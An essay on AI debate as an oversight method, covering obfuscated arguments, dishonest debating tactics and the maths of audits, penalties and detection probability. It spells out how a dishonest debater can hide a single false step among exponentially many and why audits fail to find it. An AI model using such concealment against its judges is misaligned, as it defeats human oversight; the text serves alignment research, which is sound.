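# Audit probability and detection probability for hidden flaws in AI debate

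## AI debate, hidden flaws and the idea of rare audits with heavy penalties

AI debate is a method for training or checking AI systems in which two systems argue about the answer to a question and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for tasks that people cannot supervise directly. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others by watching even if they cannot perform them, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, and showing that would require another statement, and so on. In a debate, the systems keep criticizing each other's statements until the point in dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

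### One path through a large argument

In a debate, both AI systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, developers can ask the system for its answer and skip the debate. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected most of the training debates to be judged by a model that predicts human verdicts.

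Neither debater in this game has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. But to test whether honesty wins, Irving and colleagues fixed the roles in their experiment, so that the honest debater defends the correct answer and the dishonest debater defends a wrong one. These labels are also useful for the theory. The proposal depends on their claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

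The full case for an answer is a tree containing every point and every reply to it, but the judge in a debate sees only one path through the tree. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither of them has listed the beaches, the prices or the weather. The path can still be evidence about the whole tree because an opponent helped to choose it. Bob wants to win, so he steers the debate towards the weakest part of Alice's case, and if that part stands up, the rest probably does too. Similarly, an amateur Go player who can't evaluate two professionals' moves can still learn something about who is stronger by watching them play one game and counting the score.

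Irving and colleagues make the idea exact with an example about counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below 2^n. Checking her count directly would mean testing 2^n numbers, which is more than 10^30 for n = 100. Instead, she must also say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about a hundred rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge tests. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start, because then Bob has nothing false to point at. Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that, with perfect play, a judge restricted to fast computations can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can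 solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

In every round, Bob has to know which half is false, which requires knowing the prime counts of astronomically large ranges. He can know them because the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later identified this as a weakness of the original framework, since the honest side must be able to simulate exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which it needs to simulate far fewer.

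The assumption looks more demanding in an ordinary argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. She has to commit to one place, so she can't move on to another lemma each time Bob defends the last one. This rule works well against a dishonest critic, but an honest critic who is certain the theorem is false and can't say where the proof goes wrong has no winning move. Irving and colleagues did worry that a debater might sneak in a faulty statement without the other side pointing it out, but they left the question to experiment.

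### Debates between people on physics problems

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported such experiments, with people in place of the AI systems. (Christiano is one of the original proposal's three authors.) The debaters had studied more physics than the judges. Elizabeth Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for his podcast AXRP that this was deliberate, to represent the gap between a strong AI system and its overseer. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive, so the team screened them. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected for careful people who knew little physics. Much of the work was less formal. *Writeup*, an earlier account of the project, describes mostly internal rounds in which the team tried out its own rules and looked for ways to break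 them.

They found several dishonest tactics. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team imposed a fixed structure of claims and objections. These debaters also used vague words and chose a meaning later, once they could see which one helped, so the team added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved from earlier in the debate. With people, who can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead. One tactic still worked after all the changes. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to locate.

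Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. By their account it has these features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of bad steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that going through it in any simple way is unlikely to turn up a bad step.
- Neither debater knows where the bad steps are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

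The dishonest debater's ignorance matters as much as the honest debater's, because if the dishonest debater knew which step was false, cross-examination might reveal it. Barnes and Christiano's method avoids this by repeatedly splitting the claim into sub-claims whose truth the dishonest debater doesn't know either.

The judge can't easily tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, because a correct answer may also need a long argument in which nearly every step has to hold. A dishonest critic can then claim that the sound argument contains a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic would of an unsound one. Either way, the judge faces a complicated argument, one debater who says the risk of an error is low enough to trust it, and another who says the risk is too high. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument and almost always all correct in the dishonest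 one too.

The judge is stuck only if the honest debater also can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This is easy to show for a short proof in a familiar field, so the opponent's silence counts as evidence that the proof is sound. In a long argument, the opponent may have missed a flaw. Or the opponent may have been sure to find one, but for reasons the honest debater can't explain to a layperson, such as a feel for the subject that comes from having seen many examples.

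As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Even at the first branchings, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every node.

This evidence is a report of what a small group of clever people managed to construct. It gives no figure for how often such arguments beat an honest debater, and a reply to a reader's question under the post said that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts. The benefit to the dishonest side was also less obvious in free-form debates, because it has plenty of other tricks there. Irving and others had already pointed out years before that perfect play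 might be beyond what any real debater can compute. The new finding was that people could produce the situation repeatedly, in plain language, on questions that nobody had picked for the purpose. That makes a general strategy plausible, and training would reward a system for finding it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the problem among the established ones in its research agenda and asks for a dataset to study it.

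### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number too large to factor by any known practical method. The question is whether it has prime factors other than itself. It does, and the honest debater can be sure of this without knowing any of them, because fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. One such test uses Fermat's little theorem: if n is an odd prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2^14 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation does not use its factors, 3 and 5. The honest argument then has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma guarantees that any number failing the test is composite.

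The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X, so there is none at all.

Barnes and Christiano leave out a detail that their example needs. RSA-2048 is the product of two different primes, one smaller than its square root and one larger. If the second claim covered everything above X, the honest debater could always name a false claim by comparing X with the square root. The example works if the second claim covers only the numbers from X up to the square root. The dishonest debater can legitimately stop there because any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Exactly one of the two claims is then false, and the dishonest debater chooses X so that each is about equally likely to be the false one.

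Now the honest debater can reply only that one of the claims must be wrong. Identifying which one would amount to factoring the number, because anyone who could reliably pick the half that contains the factor could split that half and pick again, and would find the factor after roughly a thousand picks. This is the same as the prime-counting game, except that Bob no longer knows which claim is wrong.

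The dishonest debater can make the same complaint in return, saying that some step in the proof about the test is wrong without saying which. If the judge follows either argument down to its smallest parts, they reach a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This statement is always correct in the honest argument and nearly always correct in the dishonest one, except in the rare case where the judge has landed on the factor. The judge can tell the two arguments apart only by checking a great many steps, and a judge able to do that would hardly need a debate, since both sides could write out their arguments in full for a checker to read. Barnes and Christiano concluded from this that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters' own resources would be enough to verify.

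They rightly doubted that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look nothing alike. An honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failure to find a mistake is informative only in the first case. Judges could learn to reject the second kind of argument on sight. One reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't simply check every step of the honest proof.

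Barnes and Christiano found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. They considered whether an obfuscated argument can be recognised because it differs from the debater's actual reasons for the belief. But honest experts also work by intuition and shortcut, and to persuade a layperson they have to build a longer argument that they never used themselves. Length is not a reliable sign either. Two honest arguments that they wrote out for comparison had about thirty nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. The widest disagreement on any final claim in them was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Another reader suggested holding a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. That seems worth trying,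 though an expert's suspicion may rest on a sense that one way of setting up the problem is cleaner than another, which is hard to defend step by step.

### Auditing a few debates and punishing hard

Tax authorities also can't check every case, so they examine a few returns closely and fine evaders more than the evasion saved. Police speed checks and unannounced inspections of restaurant kitchens work on the same principle, that a heavy enough punishment can make up for rare checks. In AI debate, the judge would decide most debates in the usual way, and a small random share would go to an audit, a much closer examination after the argument is fixed. If the auditor found a flaw, the debater responsible would lose the debate and receive a large additional penalty.

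The scheme adds a penalty beyond losing the debate. In the original game, a debater stuck with a wrong answer expects to lose anyway, so it risks nothing by trying an obfuscated argument. Irving and colleagues noted more generally that when only winning or losing counts, the player who is behind has a motive to make the outcome less predictable, and misleading the judge is one way to do that. They also suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour, but only where the other player had revealed it. That would not cover obfuscated arguments, because the other player can't expose them.

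Holden Karnofsky's essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) describes both halves of the scheme separately. It considers what a fictional AI company might do if it were close to building extremely powerful systems. The essay concerns AI training in general and draws heavily on conversations with Christiano, among others. He calls the first half "skewed reinforcement". Where a supervisor sometimes misses bad behaviour, training could compensate with especially large penalties for the kinds that are hardest to detect. The second half is a programme of intense, randomised audits. For example, the company could spend a hundred times the usual effort examining a piece of AI-written code that had passed the normal checks, or re-examine episodes from early in training with better AI assistants than were available at the time.

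Karnofsky's essay treats debate and audits as separate techniques, and its audits test whether the company's training methods work. If an audit found a problem, he thinks the company should probably not just penalise the behaviour, but conclude that its methods were failing, look for better ones and warn others. He comes closest to deterrence in a remark about AI systems that monitor one another, where he expects that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could greatly reduce the returns to it.

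UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a call for research, asks under what assumptions debate protocols fail and how to design mechanisms that hold up when an AI system has options nobody foresaw. It does not propose audits with penalties, and neither do Irving and colleagues or Barnes and Christiano. Rare audits with heavy penalties for flawed debate arguments are therefore best understood as a combination of Karnofsky's two suggestions, which he did not propose for debate. Published work on obfuscated arguments has instead focused on changing the rules of the debate, as in the prover-estimator protocol, which UK AISI credits with avoiding such arguments.

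The analogy with tax is weakest on whether an audit would find the flaw, which is where the scheme needs it most. A tax inspector can compare the return with bank records, and the evader usually knows which entry is false. With an obfuscated argument, an honest debater about as able as its opponent has already searched for the flaw and failed to find it, and the opponent doesn't know where it is either. An auditor who spends a hundred times the judge's effort might still run out of time before reaching the wrong step. The auditor also can't condemn an argument merely for being long and hard to check, because honest debaters sometimes have to make such arguments too.

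The audit probability is the chance that a given debate is audited, and the developer can set it at will. The detection probability is the chance that an audit finds and confirms an existing flaw, and it depends on the argument and the auditor's ability to check it. Heavy penalties are a familiar way to make up for a low audit probability. Can they also make up for a detection probability close to zero?

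## Writing down when a penalty deters

A debater can use a flawed argument or take a safer course, either by arguing honestly or by conceding. Its gain, g, is how much more it expects to win with the flawed argument, before any penalty. If a is the audit probability and δ the detection probability, a flawed argument is both audited and found out with probability a·δ, the catch probability. A caught debater loses L, which counts both the forfeited win and any fine on top of it. On average the flawed argument therefore costs a·δ·L, and a debater that cares only about its average winnings has no reason to use it when

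a·δ·L ≥ g, or equivalently L ≥ g/(a·δ).

In theory, a heavy enough penalty can make up for any detection probability above zero, but the penalty needed can be impractically heavy.

| Audit probability (a) | Detection probability (δ) | Catch probability (a·δ) | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 25g |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 20,000g |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000g |

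If audits find four flaws in five, auditing one debate in twenty is enough to deter with a penalty of 25 times the gain, which is harsh but imaginable. If an auditor checks one random step out of a thousand and only one is false, δ is 0.1%, and the same number of audits needs a penalty 800 times as large, or 20,000g. Auditing every debate takes twenty times as many audits and still requires a penalty of 1,000g. Because the developer can't raise a above 1, L must always be at least g/δ.

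### Becker on conviction and punishment

Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and resources. He wrote the expected utility of a crime as

p·U(Y − L) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the crime, L is the punishment expressed in money (Becker used a different letter) and U is the value the offender puts on money. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to Y − p·L. The punishment cancels the income when p·L equals Y, which is the condition for debate with p in place of a·δ.

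Becker's p is the share of all offences that end in a conviction. It doesn't distinguish crimes the police never investigated from those they investigated without success, so it corresponds to the catch probability, not the audit probability alone. For ordinary crime one number may be enough, since more police and better techniques, such as fingerprinting, both raise it. In debate, paying for more audits raises only the audit probability, a.

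His analysis contains the best-known argument for rare checks and heavy punishment. If offenders respond only to the product p·L, halving the probability and doubling the punishment leaves the number of crimes unchanged, while society spends less on police and courts. By this argument, society should keep lowering p towards zero and raise the punishment to match. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a huge loss then deters them more than a larger chance of a smaller loss with the same expected value.

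But Becker doubted that real offenders are like this. People with judicial experience commonly held that the probability of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment, and he cited studies of seven types of felony in the United States that usually found the same. In his model, this pattern means that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Deterring a debater that likes risk would take a penalty above g/(a·δ). Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high. Human auditors might likewise ask for more certainty before confirming a flaw if they knew the penalty was 20,000 times the debater's gain, which would lower δ further.

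Becker also discusses Jeremy Bentham's rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". He thought the rule correct if the probability is fixed and only the punishment can change. If society can choose both, it is often best to make punishment both more certain and more severe for the most damaging crimes. Hidden flaws are closer to the case with a fixed probability, because once the developer audits every debate, δ is more or less fixed and only the severity of the penalty can still change.

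### Checks that reliably expose cheating

Cryptographers have worked with a similar idea in secure computation, where people who don't trust one another compute something jointly from their private data. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) designed protocols for participants who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught, such as companies and institutions for which the embarrassment would be too damaging. Each protocol has a "deterrence factor", ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest participants detect an attempt to cheat. Frequent checks alone don't make ε high, because the checks must also detect the cheating.

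Their two-party protocol shows where the number comes from. One participant prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one of them to see whether they are correct, then uses the copy left over. With ℓ copies, a single faulty one escapes only if it is the copy left unopened, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each piece of input into m random shares, and the full deterrence factor is

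ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)·(1 − 2^(1−m)).

Setting both numbers to 3 gives a detection probability of one half, and setting both to 10 gives about nine tenths. If the cheat weighs only its gain g against the penalty, the smallest penalty that deters is 2g in the first case and about 1.1g in the second. Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009), in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, accepted a lower detection probability of one quarter, which would need a penalty of 4g. Their protocol uses roughly twice the resources of one with no protection against cheating.

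These penalties are small because opening a faulty copy shows that it is faulty. Which copies get opened is random, much like which debates get audited, but δ is practically 1 for any opened copy. Opening an obfuscated argument doesn't expose its flaw in the same way.

In the strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, a cheater who is caught learns nothing about the other participants' data. They compare the weaker alternative to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. This is why L includes the forfeited win. If a caught debater kept the win, a fine would have to cancel its value.

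A later paper, *Calling Out Cheaters*, strengthens the penalty instead of the check. An honest participant who detects cheating receives a certificate that it can publish as proof. The paper argues that public humiliation or legal trouble is so much worse than private detection that even a small deterrence factor will then be enough. This is Becker's trade-off with an added safeguard, because nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent participant.

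### False alarms

Auditors of debates can't promise that. Suppose an audit condemns a sound argument with probability f. An honest debater then expects to lose a·f·L to mistaken audits, and only the difference between its losses and those of a dishonest debater does any deterring. The condition becomes

a·(δ − f)·L ≥ g.

Here δ has to include audits that condemn a flawed argument but point to the wrong step, because the debater is penalized for those too. If δ falls to f, audits condemn sound and flawed arguments equally often, so the left side is zero and no penalty deters flawed arguments. If δ fell below f, a heavier penalty would make honest arguments less attractive than flawed ones.

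A false-alarm rate that hardly matters for findable flaws can therefore make it impossible to deter hidden ones. With a = 5% and δ = 80%, a false-alarm rate of 1% raises the smallest penalty that deters from 25g to about 25.3g. With δ = 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% doubles it from 20,000g to 40,000g, and at 0.1% no penalty is enough. Few human checkers of long technical arguments could credibly claim a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

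The honest debater may also have the option of conceding, which leaves no argument to audit. At a penalty of 40,000g and a false-alarm rate of one in two thousand, it expects to lose g per debate to mistaken audits. If an honest win is worth about g more than conceding, the debater does about as well by conceding, and the penalty starts to deter correct answers as well as wrong ones. Becker's formula doesn't cover this because it punishes only offenders, though he mentions in a footnote that it could be extended to arrests and trials that end without a conviction.

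### When rewards have a limit

So far the developer could make L as large as it liked, but the formal models of debate limit it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a game in which the judging procedure gives one debater a payoff between −1 and 1 and the other debater the negative of that payoff. The game has no move for conceding, so suppose we add one with a payoff of 0. If a flawed argument gets a payoff of 1 when nobody catches it, then g = 1. The developer can lower a caught debater's payoff from 1 to −1 at most, so L = 2. The condition becomes 2·a·δ ≥ 1, so the catch probability a·δ must be at least one half.

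This rules out even the mildest scheme in the table, whose catch probability was 4%. Auditing every debate would help only if each audit had at least a 50% chance of finding the flaw. The payoff of 0 for conceding is also higher than in an ordinary win-or-lose debate, where conceding means losing and has a payoff of −1. Then g = 2 and L = 2, and only certain detection deters, because a caught debater ends up no worse off than one that conceded at the start.

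The developer can get around the limit by making ordinary wins smaller. Suppose the payoff is w for winning, 0 for conceding and −1 for being caught. Then g = w and L = 1 + w, so the condition becomes w ≤ a·δ/(1 − a·δ). At a catch probability of 4%, w can be at most about 0.042. At 0.005%, it can be at most about 0.00005. Nearly the whole payoff range is then reserved for a penalty that is almost never applied, and the difference between winning and conceding, which is supposed to teach the system to argue well, is about one part in 20,000 of that range.

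### The thin margin in rational proofs

This kind of margin appears in rational proofs, where a weak verifier pays a powerful prover for the answer to a hard problem, under a payment rule that makes the truth the most profitable answer. Azar and Micali introduced the method in *Rational Proofs* (2012), with payments between zero and a fixed budget. Campanelli and Datta point out in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational* that the prover needn't put up any collateral, so a liar simply earns less than it could have. Azar and Micali's definition requires the true answer to earn more on average than any false one, but sets no minimum for the difference.

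One of their examples shows how small the difference can be. The prover states how many of the 2^n settings of n true-or-false variables make a logical formula true, which is also a claim about the fraction that do. The verifier tries one setting at random and pays the prover using a scoring rule for forecasts that makes the average payment highest when the claimed fraction is the true one. If the true fraction is t and the prover claims c, the prover loses 2(t − c)² on average. For a formula with 100 variables, a count that is wrong by one lowers the prover's average payment by about 10^−60, when the largest possible payment is 2.

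That is enough for a perfectly rational prover, who knows the right count and takes any extra payment, however small. But the incentive to give the right count is far too weak for anyone to notice. The example is a useful warning because the verifier's random check resembles an audit that looks at one step of a huge argument.

Later work treats this as a defect. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, observe that an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, and that real service providers may be too lazy or not rational enough to care. They measure this margin with the protocol's utility gap, u. With a total budget of 1, a prover who gives a wrong answer loses at least 1/u, so a large u means a weak incentive. Raising the budget to B raises the loss to B/u, which helps if the prover ignores small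 sums, but the loss is still the same share of the budget.

How much a bigger budget can help depends on how fast u grows with the size of the problem. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) distinguishes losses that stay constant, losses that shrink like 1/n^k for problem size n and constant k, and losses that shrink exponentially, which it calls negligible. A budget that grows at a moderate rate can offset the 1/n^k kind, and Azar's doctoral thesis, *Super-efficient rational proofs*, used such budgets to impose large penalties for lying. Offsetting exponentially small losses would take an exponentially large budget, and the same is true for a developer who wants to punish a flaw hidden among exponentially many steps.

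The deterrence condition needs a margin. When a·δ·L equals g, the flawed argument and the safer course are equally good, so a debater that responds only to noticeable differences has no reason to change. Making the flawed argument worse by a margin m requires a penalty of (g + m)/(a·δ). When the catch probability a·δ is 0.005%, a margin of 0.1g adds 2,000g to the penalty.

The problem can persist under new debate rules. The prover-estimator protocol guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1). Here ρ is the sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few wrong sub-claims overturn the conclusion, and d is the number of times the protocol splits a claim into smaller ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate ρ = 4 for the claim that most studies of a drug support it, when two thirds do. With that sensitivity at every level and five levels of splitting, the guaranteed payoff is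 1/4,096.

### Debaters with no safer course

The analysis above compares a flawed argument with something else the debater could have done. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal game, the first debater has such an alternative because it chooses whether to answer yes or no. If a penalty makes the wrong answer unprofitable, the first debater can give the right one. The opponent has no such choice, and its task is to dispute a true claim whenever the first debater answers correctly.

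When roles are fixed, as in Irving and colleagues' experiment, no penalty can deter the dishonest debater from arguing the wrong side. Any complete argument it makes will contain an error, because a valid argument from true premises can't reach a false conclusion. A heavy penalty therefore lowers the average payoff of every option the debater has.

If a debater assigned a wrong answer can concede, the condition for deterrence holds again, provided conceding earns a higher reward than getting caught. Without that option, the debater can still choose among flawed arguments, and it has a reason to prefer hidden flaws because the penalty falls most heavily on those that audits find easily. A developer who wants penalties to discourage wrong answers therefore has to let debaters pick their answers or withdraw, even if assigned sides are more convenient for testing the judge.

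## Calculating the chance that an audit finds the flaw

The detection probability depends on how many steps an argument has, how many are false, and how much the auditor knows about where the false ones are. It can be calculated exactly for the worst kind of hidden flaw, because the appendix to Barnes and Christiano's post gives a method for hiding one false step among as many true ones as a debater likes.

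### One false step among 2^k

Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. It then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. Together these two claims would prove F, but exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. Finding out which claim is false therefore means finding out whether A is true.

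The debater then splits both claims again. To split any claim X, it picks a fresh 50% statement B and claims:

- If B is true, then X is true.
- If the claim above is true, then X is true.

If X is true, both the upper and lower claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, the upper claim if B is true and the lower claim if B is false. Starting from a false claim, each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one false, so k rounds hide one false step among N = 2^k. If nobody can do better than guess whether the statements the debater picked are true, every step is equally likely to be the false one.

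Barnes and Christiano also give a version for ordinary language. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps to prove the answer. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many useful false assumptions that its original claim is easy to defend.

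The formal version is useful for counting, but its steps are odd because nobody can check "if B, then A" without knowing something about A and B. An auditor who could tell whether those statements are true wouldn't need to search for the false step. Knowing whether A is true would show which half of the argument contains it, the next statement would show which quarter, and k correct answers would identify it. Hiding a flaw this way therefore works only where a judge can check the smallest steps but nobody can check the larger claims above them. The RSA-2048 example meets this condition because a short range of numbers is easy to test for factors and half of the whole range is not. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about formal models of debate, extends the example to many ranges, of which at most two contain a factor, and the honest debater has no better option than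 to check them all.

### What twenty checks find

An auditor who checks m different steps at random, out of N steps of which one is false, finds the false one with probability

δ = m/N = m/2^k.

The table shows the results for an audit of 20 steps. The last column applies the deterrence condition, assuming the developer audits one debate in twenty.

| Rounds of splitting (k) | Steps (N) | Detection probability (δ) | Smallest penalty that deters |
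|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 31% | 64g |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2% | 1,024g |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% | about 1,050,000g |

Every extra round halves δ and doubles the penalty. The dishonest debater can add rounds with little effort, since it writes out only the branch under discussion and each extra round requires just one more pair of claims. If the developer responds by auditing every debate instead of one in twenty, the debater can more than cancel that twentyfold increase by adding five rounds, which shrink δ by a factor of 32.

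Nearly all of this difficulty comes from not knowing where to look. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power and the honest one can always point to the error. One debater writes down the result of every small operation in a computation. The other names an operation it says is wrong, and the judge reads that operation's address, claimed result and two inputs. For a computation of 2^20 (1,048,576) operations, this takes 23 bits, 20 of them for the address. When nobody can supply the address, an auditor has to check half the operations, or 524,288, to have an even chance of finding the false one.

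The outlook is much better for an argument that can survive a few mistakes. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least a tenth of its steps are wrong. Twenty random checks then miss every wrong step with a probability of at most 0.9^20, or 12%, so δ is at least 88%. With one debate in twenty audited, a penalty of about 23g deters. The number of steps has dropped out of the calculation, and the result is practically the same for a thousand steps as for a million. More generally, if a share ε of a long argument's steps is false,

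δ ≈ 1 − (1 − ε)^m,

and about 1/ε checks are enough for a good chance of finding one.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) builds on this idea to remove the second debater. A single AI system proves its result to a weak verifier who can consult human judgement only a few times. The paper calls a computation robust if changing a share ε of the human answers never changes the output. For robust computations, the verifier can spot-check about 1/ε answers instead of all of them. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such scheme works for every computation without an assumption like robustness, because the verifier has to check every answer when the output depends on all of them being right.

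They consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. They suggest making results robust by rephrasing a question or by putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but much less against a hidden flaw. If a thousand steps all have to hold and five people judge each one, three wrong answers out of 5,000 are enough for a false step to pass as true. The argument itself has to contain independent lines of support, which asking more people about each step doesn't add.

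Barnes and Christiano similarly concluded from their experiments that debate could be trusted only with arguments in which a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. They also believed that such arguments can't justify many important decisions. They had no count to support this, but if they were right, the 88% case is the less common one among important decisions.

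### Rare deep audits and frequent shallow ones

A developer with a fixed budget can check a little of every debate or a great deal of a few. Suppose the budget allows an average of B checks per debate. If the developer audits a share a of the debates, each audit can cover B/a steps. For an argument with one false step, the catch probability is

a·δ = a·(B/a)/N = B/N.

The audit probability cancels out, so one check in every debate catches as many flaws, on average, as a hundred checks in one debate out of a hundred. The smallest penalty that deters is gN/B, so the developer can reduce it only by running more checks or by getting debaters to make shorter arguments. The audit probability starts to matter once an audit covers the whole argument, because making audits rarer still leaves part of the budget unused and lowers the chance of catching a flaw.

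Spreading the checks out works better when there are several false steps, because finding one is enough to catch the debater and finding a second in the same audit adds nothing. The next table compares the two cases for a budget of one check per debate.

| How the developer spends the budget | Catch probability, one false step in 1,024 | Catch probability, one step in ten false |
|---|---|---|
| Every debate, 1 check | 0.1% | 10% |
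| 1 debate in 20, 20 checks | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 debate in 100, 100 checks | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 debate in 2,048, all 1,024 steps | 0.05% | 0.05% |

By this calculation, deep audits never catch more flaws than shallow ones for the same total effort. Karnofsky suggests spending a hundred times the usual effort on an audit. Doing so for one debate in a hundred would take as much effort as a second ordinary look at every debate, and would catch as many lone flaws. To be worth concentrating, the extra effort has to provide something that a hundred ordinary looks can't, such as an experiment or the opinion of a specialist who recognises the false step. Fixed overhead for each audit, such as the time an auditor needs to learn the subject, also favours fewer, deeper audits.

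Mistakes by the auditor count against depth. Suppose an auditor wrongly rejects a true step with a small probability e. Over m checks, the false-alarm rate f is about m·e. Flawed arguments suffer these mistaken rejections as well, so they cancel out of δ − f, and the smallest penalty stays at about gN/B. The honest debater still has to pay for them, though. It loses about B·e·L per debate, which at that penalty comes to

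e·N·g.

The budget also cancels out. If auditors wrongly reject one true step in a thousand, an honest debater loses about g per debate to false alarms with a 1,024-step argument, and about 1,000g with a million-step argument. When an honest win is worth about g more than conceding, honest debaters do better to concede unless auditors wrongly reject fewer than one true step in N.

A very deep audit makes this worse, because it gives a single argument many chances to raise a false alarm. An auditor with the same error rate who checks all 1,024 steps of a sound argument will reject it 64% of the time. A second, independent check of each rejected step would solve most of the problem with little extra work. It wouldn't help where a step is ambiguous and the second auditor is likely to misread it the same way as the first.

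### Measuring how easily a conclusion is overturned

The arguments so far have been two extremes, one that a single false step ruins and one that survives until a tenth of its steps are false. Most real arguments mix the two. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that covers any fixed rule for combining sub-claims into a conclusion. The measure is called fractional block sensitivity and comes from the study of how many queries a computation needs. It is the sensitivity ρ that appeared in the guarantee for the prover-estimator protocol.

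A set of a claim's sub-claims is critical if reversing all the debater's answers to them would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition.

Dividing the weights by ρ gives probabilities that an auditor can use to choose one sub-claim to check. The chosen sub-claim belongs to any given critical set with probability at least 1/ρ. If the debater's conclusion is wrong, the sub-claims it answered wrongly form a critical set, so the auditor picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. No other way of choosing a single sub-claim guarantees a higher probability.

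Some examples:

- If a conclusion needs all n sub-claims to be true, each sub-claim is a critical set on its own and needs a weight of 1. The total is ρ = n.
- Suppose a claim stands if most of 99 published papers support it, and the debater says that 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 have to be false for the claim to fail, so a paper picked at random from the 66 is false with a chance of at least 17/66, about one in four. This makes ρ about 4, however many papers there are.
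- If the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false paper is enough to overturn it. Then ρ = 50, and the opponent has no choice but to check all 50.

The last two examples use the same majority vote with different margins, so sensitivity depends on the debater's answers as well as on the form of the argument. An argument that fails only when more than a tenth of its steps are wrong has a ρ of at most 10.

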